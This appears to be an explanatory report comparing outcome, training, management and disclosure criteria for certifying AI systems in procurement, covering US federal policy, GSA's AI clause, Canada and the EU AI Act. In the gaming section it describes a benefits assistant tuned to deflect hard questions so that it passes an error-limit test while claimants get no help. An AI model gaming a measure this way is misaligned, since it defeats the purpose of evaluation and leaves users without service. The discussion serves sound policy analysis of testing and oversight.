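# Process-based and outcome-based criteria for certifying AI systems in procurement

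## What a buyer can require of an AI vendor

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems through procurement, much as they buy software or vehicles. An agency states what it needs, vendors bid, the agency chooses one, and a contract sets out what the vendor must deliver and prove. For an AI system, the proof can concern how the system behaves, how its developer made it, or how the vendor runs its business. People disagree about which kind of proof a buyer should insist on, partly because a vendor can supply any one of them and still deliver a poor system.

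Conformity assessment is the general term for checking something against requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows an international standard in defining it as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. EU product law uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it.

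The vendor (the "first party"), the buyer (the "second party") or an independent third party can check whether a product complies. A vendor that has checked its own product may sign a statement that it complies, usually called an attestation in government contracting. A statement of compliance from an independent body is called a certification. Carnahan and Phelps describe the vendor's own statement as the usual choice where a failure would have minor consequences, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. Third-party certification gives more confidence because the certifier has to be free of commercial pressure from both the vendor and the buyer.

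ISO 9001, a widely used quality standard, applies to an organisation's management system. An ISO 9001 certificate therefore shows a buyer that an auditor found the required procedures in place at the company. Product certification, a separate process with its own rules, covers whether a particular product works.

### How developers make a language model

An assistant that answers questions in ordinary language normally runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how such a system is built in stages. Developers first collect text and filter it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next fragment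 of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its "weights") to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no consistent way of answering people. Given a question about housing benefit, it might well produce more questions on the subject instead of an answer.

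Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and mark the better one. The developer usually trains a second model to predict these ratings, then trains the language model further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. What the language model learns depends on who the raters were and what the developer told them to prefer.

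Some developers also train from a constitution, a written statement of values and rules for the model to follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new one in January 2026. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which later versions can learn from. Fortune (2026) describes the underlying method as one in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against the principles, so that the developer relies less on human ratings. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

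The model is only one component of what an agency buys. The vendor adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation, such as "answer only questions about benefits"), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and often a tool for looking up current rules. The vendor can change any of these without retraining the model, and can also update the model after delivery. One company may have trained the model and another assembled the assistant, while the agency's own staff wrote the system prompt.

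A buyer could set requirements for any training step that shapes the weights, such as which texts the developer left out, who rated the answers, or which constitution the developer used. Requiring a particular filter is similar, since it also prescribes a means instead of a result. However, the buyer can examine a filter in the finished product but can't examine the training directly, because it happened earlier and somewhere else.

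### Outcome, training, management and disclosure

Engineers have long distinguished performance requirements from design requirements. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. This adds a third type, the planning-stage rule, which requires a firm to analyse its risks and write procedures for them but does not dictate what the procedures must say.

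For an AI vendor the stages translate fairly directly:

- An **outcome criterion** is a requirement on what the system does. The buyer checks it by measuring the system's behaviour.
- A **training criterion** is a requirement on how the developer made the model, for example by RLHF or from a constitution.
- A **management criterion** is a requirement on how the vendor organises its work, such as risk reviews, records and audits.

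A **disclosure requirement** obliges the vendor to hand over information without prescribing a method or a level of performance.

The term "process-based" is confusing because it covers both management criteria and training criteria. Coglianese and Lazer mention that earlier scholars had used it for what they call management-based rules, and people discussing AI also use it for training methods. Both kinds of criteria are requirements on means, but they make opposite assumptions about whether the buyer or the vendor knows more. To prescribe a training method, a buyer has to know which method produces good behaviour. A buyer who prescribes risk management instead doesn't need to know this, but is betting that the vendor knows more and will use its knowledge if the contract obliges it to plan.

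Evidence that a risk-management process works is poor evidence that a particular training technique works, and vice versa. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to identify where in production they can control contamination, set a limit for each of those points and keep records. The plants choose the limits and techniques themselves. If those rules made meat safer, that is a reason to consider asking AI vendors for risk registers, but not for RLHF. Similarly, an experiment in which a constitution made a model more honest would leave open whether risk committees are useful.

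The label "process-based" can be badly misleading. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based regulation of general-purpose AI. They think regulators cannot sensibly prescribe how to build it, because models differ in architecture, small changes in data can alter behaviour, and developers cannot produce exactly the same model twice. Anyone who took their chapter as support for "process-based" rules and then wrote a mandatory training method into a contract would be doing what they advise against.

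### An assistant for benefits questions

Suppose an agency wants to buy an assistant that answers the public's questions about who qualifies for benefits, how much they receive, and which documents they must send by when. A wrong answer can cost a claimant a month's rent. The agency could write any of the following clauses into the contract. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of requirement | Sample clause | Evidence that would satisfy it |
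|---|---|---|
| Outcome criterion | "The assistant shall give accurate information. On 1,000 questions that the agency has written and kept from the vendor, no more than 20 answers may misstate a rule, an amount or a deadline." | The answers of the version that the vendor will deliver, with caseworkers' marks |
| Training criterion | "The developer shall have trained the model by RLHF, using raters who include benefits caseworkers and whose instructions favour an admission of doubt over a confident guess." | The instructions, records of who the raters were, samples of their ratings, and logs that link this work to the delivered version |
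| Management criterion | "The vendor shall keep a register of the ways in which the assistant could mislead claimants, review it every quarter and before each update, and record its response to every reported error." | The register, the minutes and the error log, with an auditor's finding that staff follow the procedure |
| Disclosure requirement | "Before signature and at each update, the vendor shall give the agency the model's name and version, a summary of its training data and the results of every accuracy test it has run." | Complete and truthful documents, whatever they reveal |

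The outcome clause follows a scheme that *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) takes from an earlier writer, Hemenway. Under this scheme, a usable performance standard has a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. Here the requirement is accurate information, the criterion is 20 answers in 1,000, and the test is a held-back one, whose questions the vendor has not seen. Without the numbers and the test, the clause would be nearly impossible to enforce. It would amount to something like "Be safe", which one co-author often heard described at the US aviation regulator as the purest performance standard of all.

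A vendor whose assistant scored perfectly on the 1,000 questions would still fail the training clause if no caseworker had rated any answers. A vendor could also fully meet the training and management clauses and deliver an assistant that gets a third of the deadlines wrong. The agency would then have to rely on another term of the contract to reject the assistant.

A vendor that built its assistant on another company's model may have none of the records that the training clause requires, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how developers make most advanced models.

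### Two hard cases

The boundaries between these kinds of requirement are not sharp. Montgomery and colleagues quote a US court's remark that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. When a clause is hard to classify, it helps to ask what a vendor could get wrong while still complying with it.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual test of software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion, but the software does not have to pass. An independent auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and how the groups' rates compare, and the employer must publish a summary. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law "does not require any specific actions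 based on the results". Employers that skip the audit do risk significant penalties, and in January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper was still urging them to obtain a compliant one, in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But an employer can comply with Local Law 144 while using a tool that selects groups at very different rates, although it may still breach anti-discrimination law.

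So the rule is a disclosure requirement, even though it concerns behaviour. Coglianese and Crum call this kind of requirement "performance disclosure". The benefits agency would be imposing one if it asked vendors to test their assistants on the 1,000 questions and report the scores. If it also set a pass mark, it would have an outcome criterion. The same is arguably true if it ranked the bids by score, since a vendor could then lose the contract for having a worse assistant.

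The other hard case is a clause requiring the model to follow its published constitution. This is an outcome criterion because it concerns the model's behaviour, though it looks like a training criterion because constitutions are a training tool. A developer could comply without having used the document in training, provided the model behaved as the text prescribes. OpenAI makes much the same point when it describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", since the document sets out the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how to produce it. The clause is unusual for an outcome criterion because the vendor wrote the standard.

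Compliance with a vendor's published specification can also be tested, within limits. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models comply with the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific provisions. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which was grading its own answers. The conversations were simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because a trivial lapse counts as much as a grave one. Still, no model in the comparison would have met a clause that required full compliance. A workable clause therefore needs a threshold. It also needs to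 fix the version of the specification, so that the vendor can't cure a breach by editing the text.

Some provisions in these documents concern the company's intentions rather than the model's conduct. The Model Spec, for instance, includes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and no set of test conversations could show whether the company keeps it. A document may also not cover the product on sale. Anthropic says that it wrote its constitution for its general-access models and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so a buyer of a specialised version would have to ask how far the constitution applies.

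A buyer can also base the other kinds of clause on the constitution. A duty to train the model from it is a training criterion, a duty to publish it is a disclosure requirement, and a duty to review every reported departure from it is a management criterion.

### Gaming, fraud and honest failure

Any of these clauses invites gaming, which means meeting the wording or measure of a requirement without delivering what it is meant to secure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes gaming in England's National Health Service, where the government had tied managers' careers to published targets, as "hitting the target and missing the point". One target said that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours. According to a voter who raised the problem with the prime minister in 2005, this meant that patients in many places could no longer book an appointment more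 than 48 hours ahead.

The sample outcome clause for the benefits assistant has a similar loophole. It limits misstatements, so a vendor could easily pass by tuning the assistant to answer every difficult question with "please telephone your local office." Claimants with the most complicated cases would then get no help from it.

A vendor that invents test results, or signs an attestation it knows is untrue, commits fraud by lying about meeting the requirement. Scholars often group fraud with meeting a requirement without doing much about the problem behind it. Coglianese and Crum, for example, count false test results as one way to game a disclosure rule, alongside the milder one of scoring well without doing as much about the real problem. The distinction matters to a buyer because the remedies differ. To deal with fraud, the agency needs access to the evidence and penalties for lying.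 Neither would help much with the assistant that tells users to telephone their office, since every document is genuine and the vendor has done what the contract says, so the agency has to write a better clause.

An honest vendor's failure can look like gaming to a buyer. Bevan and Hood distinguish "honest triers", who share the aims of those in charge and do not massage their figures, but may still perform badly. Such a vendor might exceed the limit of 20 errors and report it. It might also pass in good faith and then do badly in use, because the agency's test questions were tidier than the ones claimants type. It would then have met the measure without delivering the service, just like a vendor that gamed the test. The difference is whether the vendor aimed its work at the measure or at the service, and the buyer cannot tell which from the test score alone.

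## What government contracts ask AI vendors to show

US federal policy on buying language models comes from three sources. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, mainly sets out how the models should behave. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, tells them what evidence to collect from vendors, mostly documents. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that the whole government can buy from, has written a clause that binds vendors and lets the government run its own tests. Vendors have objected to parts of that testing right since the first draft.

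### The order's two principles

The order allows agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) quotes both principles and explains how agencies should apply them.

Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicting. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs, unless the user prompts the model for those judgments or can readily see them.

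Truth-seeking is an incomplete outcome criterion. It states a requirement in words, as Montgomery and colleagues expect of a performance standard, but sets no numerical threshold and specifies no test. One official could therefore fail a benefits assistant for giving one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers, while another could pass an assistant that got 100 wrong.

The neutrality principle combines two kinds of requirement. It requires a nonpartisan tool, which an agency can check, at least in principle, by asking the model questions and examining its answers. It also bans intentional encoding, which concerns how the developer made the model and what the developer intended. The ban is therefore largely a training criterion, although an unusual one, because it forbids a method instead of prescribing one.

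Two models could have the same political slant for different reasons. One might have picked it up by accident from the text its developer collected, while the other's developer told its raters to favour one party. Neither model would be a neutral tool, but only the second developer would have broken the ban. An agency could not discover this from the models' answers, which would be the same. It would need to see the raters' instructions or hear from someone who had.

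The exception also allows a developer to encode a judgment that users can readily see, so a developer could presumably avoid the ban by publishing the system prompt that tells the model to take a side.

### What OMB has agencies collect

Vought sets two levels of evidence. In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must ask for at least:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer says what the product is and isn't for
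- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions)
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox.

An agency that needs more assurance, because of how it plans to use the model, can also ask about:

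- **Training and configuration.** This covers steps in training that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt, the content filters, and the vendor's use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs). It also covers any training abroad and any changes that the developer made to satisfy a foreign government.
- **Evaluations.** The agency can request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy.
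- **Controls.** Examples are tools for adding the agency's own instructions or comparing models, and features that make the model cite its sources.
- **Changes by intermediaries.** A vendor that did not develop the model can be asked what filters, prompts or further training it has added.

Almost all of these requirements can be met by disclosure alone. Many of the questions concern training, but any answer is acceptable, so a vendor that did no red teaming can meet the requirement by saying so. The bias tests, like the audits under New York's Local Law 144, have no pass mark. The feedback channel is a management criterion, though a vendor could arguably satisfy it without reading the feedback.

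In the memo, Vought suggests that public-facing models, such as the benefits assistant, may need extra documents. The agency could then receive all the documents, including good scores on political prompts, without anyone having asked the assistant about housing benefit. Vought leaves agencies to decide whether the documents show compliance. He tells them to seek enough information to assess the vendor's "risk management actions", so how well the vendor manages risk serves as evidence of how well the model behaves.

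The memo also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. The benefits agency can still measure the assistant's answers by asking it questions, but without such data an outside expert could find out less about the model's internal workings.

Agencies should state in the contract that the disclosure duties in the two lists above are "material to eligibility and payment". This wording is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a breach the agency has identified. An agency that wants the same leverage when a system gives wrong answers would be wise to label a performance requirement as material too.

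M-26-04 applies to every solicitation agencies have issued since 11 December 2025. Where practicable, agencies should also add its terms to existing contracts before extending them. The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them. It also exempts models obtained under a free, open-source licence, but agencies should still look into how those models behave. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

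Two OMB memos from April 2025 give testing a larger role. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. For uses it classes as high-impact, the agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the system afterwards. M-25-22 governs how agencies buy AI and encourages them to base contracts on performance. Vought also cites M-25-22 for the idea that vendors should update their disclosures when they add AI features to a product under contract. The testing duty in M-25-21 falls on the agency, so a vendor has to help only as far as its contract requires, a gap that GSA's clause addresses.

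### GSA's clause, from March to October 2026

GSA released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It announced a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. It adopted a final text at the end of September, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA used a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it earlier.

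Most of the clause protects government data. For example, vendors may not train models on it and must delete it when the contract ends. The table covers only the duties that concern how a model behaves. For June, it draws on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block who compare the two drafts. For the adopted text, it draws on Will and on the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

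| Duty | Kind | March draft | June draft | Adopted clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and neutral answers | Outcome criterion, with a training criterion in the ban on encoding | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | Vendor must "ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; most of the neutrality wording gone |
| Submit to government tests | Check on outcomes | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Kept; government reveals benchmarks only if it relies on bias to act against the vendor | Kept |
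| Documents on request | Disclosure requirement | Decision processes, bias-testing methods, known biases | Much the same | Still includes bias-testing methods |
| Report changes that worsen bias, safety or truthfulness | Disclosure requirement | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Answer for other companies in the supply chain | Management criterion | Vendor responsible for their compliance | Vendor passes terms on to them or obtains their attestation | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors |
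| Pay for removal of the system after termination | Remedy | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

Under OMB's M-26-04, an agency reads the vendor's own results. The biggest addition in GSA's March draft was a right for the government to test the system itself, "as deployed and configured for government users". This matters because a vendor's published scores usually describe the model without the agency's system prompt and filters. The vendor had to supply tools so that the government could run its benchmarks automatically. The government could share results with the vendor to help with repairs, but it did not have to reveal its questions or methods.

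The draft listed what the government might test, including bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", but it set no pass mark. The government would therefore have decided after the test how many false answers were too many. This is a weak outcome criterion for vendors, who cannot know in advance what they have to achieve. It also makes an agency's decision to terminate a contract harder to defend.

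The June revision kept the government's right to test systems unannounced, without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Pullin and colleagues. It also gave vendors some protection. The government could charge them for removing a system only if it had given specific written notice of the breach and they had failed to fix it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* also lists disclosure safeguards and trade-secret protections among the changes.

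The June text was stricter in other respects. The March draft required only "commercial efforts" towards the unbiased AI principles, while the June text required the vendor to ensure compliance. It also listed ways a vendor might introduce ideology, such as the choice of training data, further training or the system prompt. The list made the ban on encoding ideology more definite, but a breach still depended on the vendor's intention.

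Will quotes the adopted clause as reserving the right to "automated assessments" on the same list of subjects, but does not report whether the benchmarks remain secret. The more important change is to what the vendor promises. In the June text, the vendor promised truthful answers, so a false one was evidence of a breach. The adopted text requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model for factual accuracy. If the benefits assistant gets a third of its deadlines wrong, the vendor can argue that it made such efforts. GSA has thus turned an outcome criterion into something closer to a process criterion, without naming any method that would count as reasonable.

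The government can still suspend use of a bad system "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the vendor had dealt with the performance issues. An agency could suspend the benefits assistant without proving a breach. But to make the vendor pay anything, it would probably have to show that the vendor's efforts fell short, and a test score alone would not prove that.

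Procurement lawyers and civil-liberties groups mostly welcomed the retreat from the neutrality wording. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the government procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who says the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology worries that an administration could read even "reasonable efforts" broadly enough to press a political agenda on vendors. Both concerns come from the lack of a published measure, since an official who dislikes a model's answers can call them ideological and the vendor has no score to cite in reply.

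### What the industry asked for

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial goods and services to the government, commented on both drafts. Its response to the first, *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), called the testing scheme a "black box" in which a contractor could fail on criteria it had never seen. The coalition warned that if an agency had built the system deep into its operations, a contractor that failed would owe removal costs far out of proportion to its earnings. It asked GSA to drop the scheme, or to use objective, published standards and give contractors notice and a chance to fix problems.

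The coalition also criticized a rule in the March draft that a system must not refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This was an outcome criterion and would have been fairly easy to test. Commercial models commonly refuse to give instructions for building weapons, and the coalition asked whether a vendor would have to remove such safeguards to sell to the government. GSA had deleted the rule by June.

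The same letter urged GSA to adopt "outcome-based, risk-tiered requirements rather than prescriptive operational mandates". This request is compatible with the coalition's objection to tests of outcomes. The coalition wanted to see the "evaluation criteria", and a buyer can publish what it measures and what score it requires while keeping the questions secret, as the sample clause for the benefits assistant does.

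It is less clear that the coalition wanted outcome criteria in the sense used here. It specifically proposed that contractors "maintain a risk-aware posture" and disclose AI use that materially affects deliverables or decisions. The first is a management criterion and the second is a disclosure requirement, and neither sets a level of performance.

The June draft imposed a strict duty on outcomes, and the coalition, now writing as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, asked GSA to soften it. In its August letter, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the coalition argued that no available model can guarantee truthful answers in all circumstances. It proposed replacing the strict duty with "commercially reasonable efforts." For neutrality, it asked for objective, testable criteria or an established evaluation framework.

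The complaint about truthfulness is fair, since every vendor would have breached an absolute duty with its first wrong answer. GSA chose an efforts standard, but an error limit like the one in the sample clause would have addressed the complaint just as well and given the agency something to measure.

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticized the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Some later changes, including the effort standard and a fixed cap on removal costs, closely match the coalition's requests.

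### Selling a model someone else made

Many vendors sell a product that runs on another company's model. Suppose a small firm builds the benefits assistant this way. The firm can document its system prompt and how the assistant looks up current rules, and it can provide samples of the answers. It usually can't say how the model's developer chose the training text or tested for bias, and it can't retrain the model if the answers are slanted.

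Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and that the information available in those cases depends on whether the developer will cooperate. He says agencies should take this into account when applying the memo, but he does not say what they should do if the developer refuses.

GSA first proposed holding the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company that directly or indirectly provided the AI system. The June draft assigned separate duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. It required the contractor to write these duties into its contracts with such companies, a practice known as flowdown. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the terms would apply to companies that might not be party to the government's contract. Pullin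 and colleagues added that some might not know they were supporting a government contract.

Under the June draft, a contractor could show due diligence either by writing the requirements into its contracts with other companies (flowdown) or by having someone with authority at each company sign an attestation that the company had implemented them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said neither route was practical, because large model developers sell on standard terms that a small customer cannot negotiate and do not write attestations for individual contracts. It is also unclear how much such an attestation would prove.

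The coalition's letter shows that the problem affects each kind of requirement differently:

- For disclosure, the draft asked for the model's decision-making processes and the methods used to test it for bias. Only the developer has this information.
- For management, the draft required continuous improvement, including regular checks of outputs against verified sources. An integrator can run such checks, but it cannot correct the underlying model when they reveal an error.
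- For outcomes, an integrator could follow every rule about configuration and still be liable because the underlying model was slanted.

The June draft also required contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. This raised a similar difficulty, because a developer can update a hosted model without warning its customers, and the contractor might first learn of the change from the release notes.

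An outcome criterion is probably the easiest of these for a reseller to work with. The reseller can't produce the developer's training records, but it can test the finished assistant without the developer's help. If the assistant misstates too many deadlines, the reseller can improve how it looks up rules, add a filter or switch to another model. The assistant may still fail the test, but the reseller will know before it bids.

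The coalition proposed letting contractors rely on documents that developers already publish, such as ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. These cover how a company protects information, so they would help the benefits agency judge whether a model gets housing rules right no more than an ISO 9001 certificate would. A more promising suggestion was that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those it accepts, since it has bargaining power that a small integrator lacks.

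As far as published accounts show, GSA did not adopt that suggestion in the final text, but it did narrow the duty. A contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and shows compliance through flowdown, attestations and records of its checks. Wiley explains that the clause now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. This follows a principle Nvidia urged in its comments to GSA, which Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

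The principle suits the clause's main purpose of protecting data, and it eases a problem that PSC (2026), a contractors' association, had raised about developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If an integrator runs such a model on its own servers, the developer never touches government data and would seem to owe nothing under the clause. But the principle doesn't help anyone who wants evidence about training, because it leaves out the company that knows how the model was made. The integrator can tell the agency little beyond what the developer has published.

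### Canada's approach

Canada puts most of the burden on the department that uses a system. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. It would apply more clearly to software that assesses benefit claims than to an assistant that only answers questions. Before using a covered system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

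These are largely management criteria, but they bind the buyer instead of the vendor. The department must also test for unintended bias before launch and monitor results afterwards. If a vendor's software is proprietary, the government must keep a right of access to test it for purposes such as an audit, an investigation or a court case. That right is narrower than GSA's right to test at any time, but a Canadian department must test the systems the directive covers, while GSA's clause makes testing optional for agencies.

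## What the EU AI Act asks vendors to show

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to every company that sells a covered system in the EU, whoever the customer is, while GSA's clause applies only to vendors that have signed a contract with the US government. A European agency can therefore start from evidence the law already requires, most of which describes how the vendor works. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but it lets the vendor propose how accurate.

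The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party check of the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some biometric systems, recruitment, policing and decisions on public benefits.

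Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A type of system already on the market by then can stay on sale without further certification as long as its design does not change. The 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. An agency that buys a high-risk system in early 2027 will get the evidence described in the Act only if its contract requires it.

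### From design to CE mark

The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the agency that uses the system a "deployer". To sell a high-risk system, the provider goes through these steps:

1. It decides from the system's intended purpose whether the system is high-risk. If it thinks an Annex III system poses no significant risk, it can leave the high-risk regime, but it must document its reasons and register the system.
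2. It sets up a quality management system (Article 17) and builds the product to meet Articles 9 to 15.
3. It writes technical documentation to show that the product complies.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment, either alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.
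6. For most Annex III uses, it registers the system in an EU database.
7. After the sale, it monitors the system and reports serious incidents. If it modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

The declaration in the fifth step is an attestation. By signing it, the provider takes responsibility for the product, even when a notified body has been involved.

### The requirements by kind

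EU product law calls the requirements in this part of the Act "essential requirements". CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard from the two main European standards bodies, defines an essential requirement as one that sets the results to attain or the hazards to deal with, and leaves the technical solution open. The Act's list is more mixed than this definition suggests, because not all of its requirements are outcome criteria.

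| Article | What the provider must do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, reduce and review risks throughout the system's life, and test the system | Management criterion |
| 10 | Use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias | Mostly a training criterion |
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it up to date | Disclosure requirement, towards authorities and notified bodies |
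| 12 | Build the system to log events automatically | Outcome criterion, met by having the feature |
| 13 | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits | Disclosure requirement, towards the deployer |
| 14 | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Outcome criterion, with no measure of how well oversight works |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Outcome criterion without a number |
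| 17 | Run a quality management system covering design, testing, data, records and responsibilities | Management criterion |

Article 10 comes closest to regulating how a developer makes a model, but it doesn't prescribe a technique such as RLHF or a constitution. It requires data that suit the intended purpose and are, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a small program was trained on past benefit claims, an inspector could compare the past claimants with today's applicants. But a language model is trained mostly on text that nobody collected with benefit claimants in mind, and it is hard to see how a provider would show that such text represents them.

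The technical documentation required by Article 11 contains details of design, training and testing, but the provider only has to give it to the authorities and any notified body. The deployer is entitled to the instructions for use. An agency that wants to read the full documentation has to require access in the contract.

### "Appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of the three and prescribes no test. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not have to adopt any.

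The rest of the article requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for instance through backup arrangements. If it keeps learning after the sale, the provider must address the risk that the system's biased outputs will influence later ones. The system must also withstand attacks such as tampering with the training data or inputs crafted to make the model fail.

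Article 9 does require testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, but the provider sets them beforehand. A provider could decide that 80% of answers must be correct, meet that threshold and declare 80% accuracy. An authority that thought this too low would have to argue that 80% was not "appropriate", given the system's purpose and the state of the art.

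The Act is at least stricter than GSA's "reasonable efforts" wording, since a provider must actually achieve the appropriate level.

The declared accuracy is still useful because an agency can copy it into the contract as an outcome criterion. But it is a poor basis for comparing bids. One vendor might report the share of answers with no errors and another the share that named the right benefit, so the agency should specify the metric in its tender.

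### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sends systems down different routes:

| System | Procedure | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses internal control (Annex VI) or a notified body (Annex VII) | Only if the provider chooses it |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, where it has not, or none exist | Annex VII | Yes |
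| All other uses in Annex III | Annex VI | No |
| Products under Annex I | The procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt itself where standards are missing or inadequate.

Under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and examines its technical documentation against the product requirements. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. Annex VI adds no test to those that Article 9 already requires, and nobody outside the company has to see the results before the system goes on sale. The CE mark on most Annex III systems will therefore be based on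 the provider's own assessment.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and afterwards it audits the provider periodically. Its powers to look further depend on what it needs:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where that is relevant and necessary for its task.
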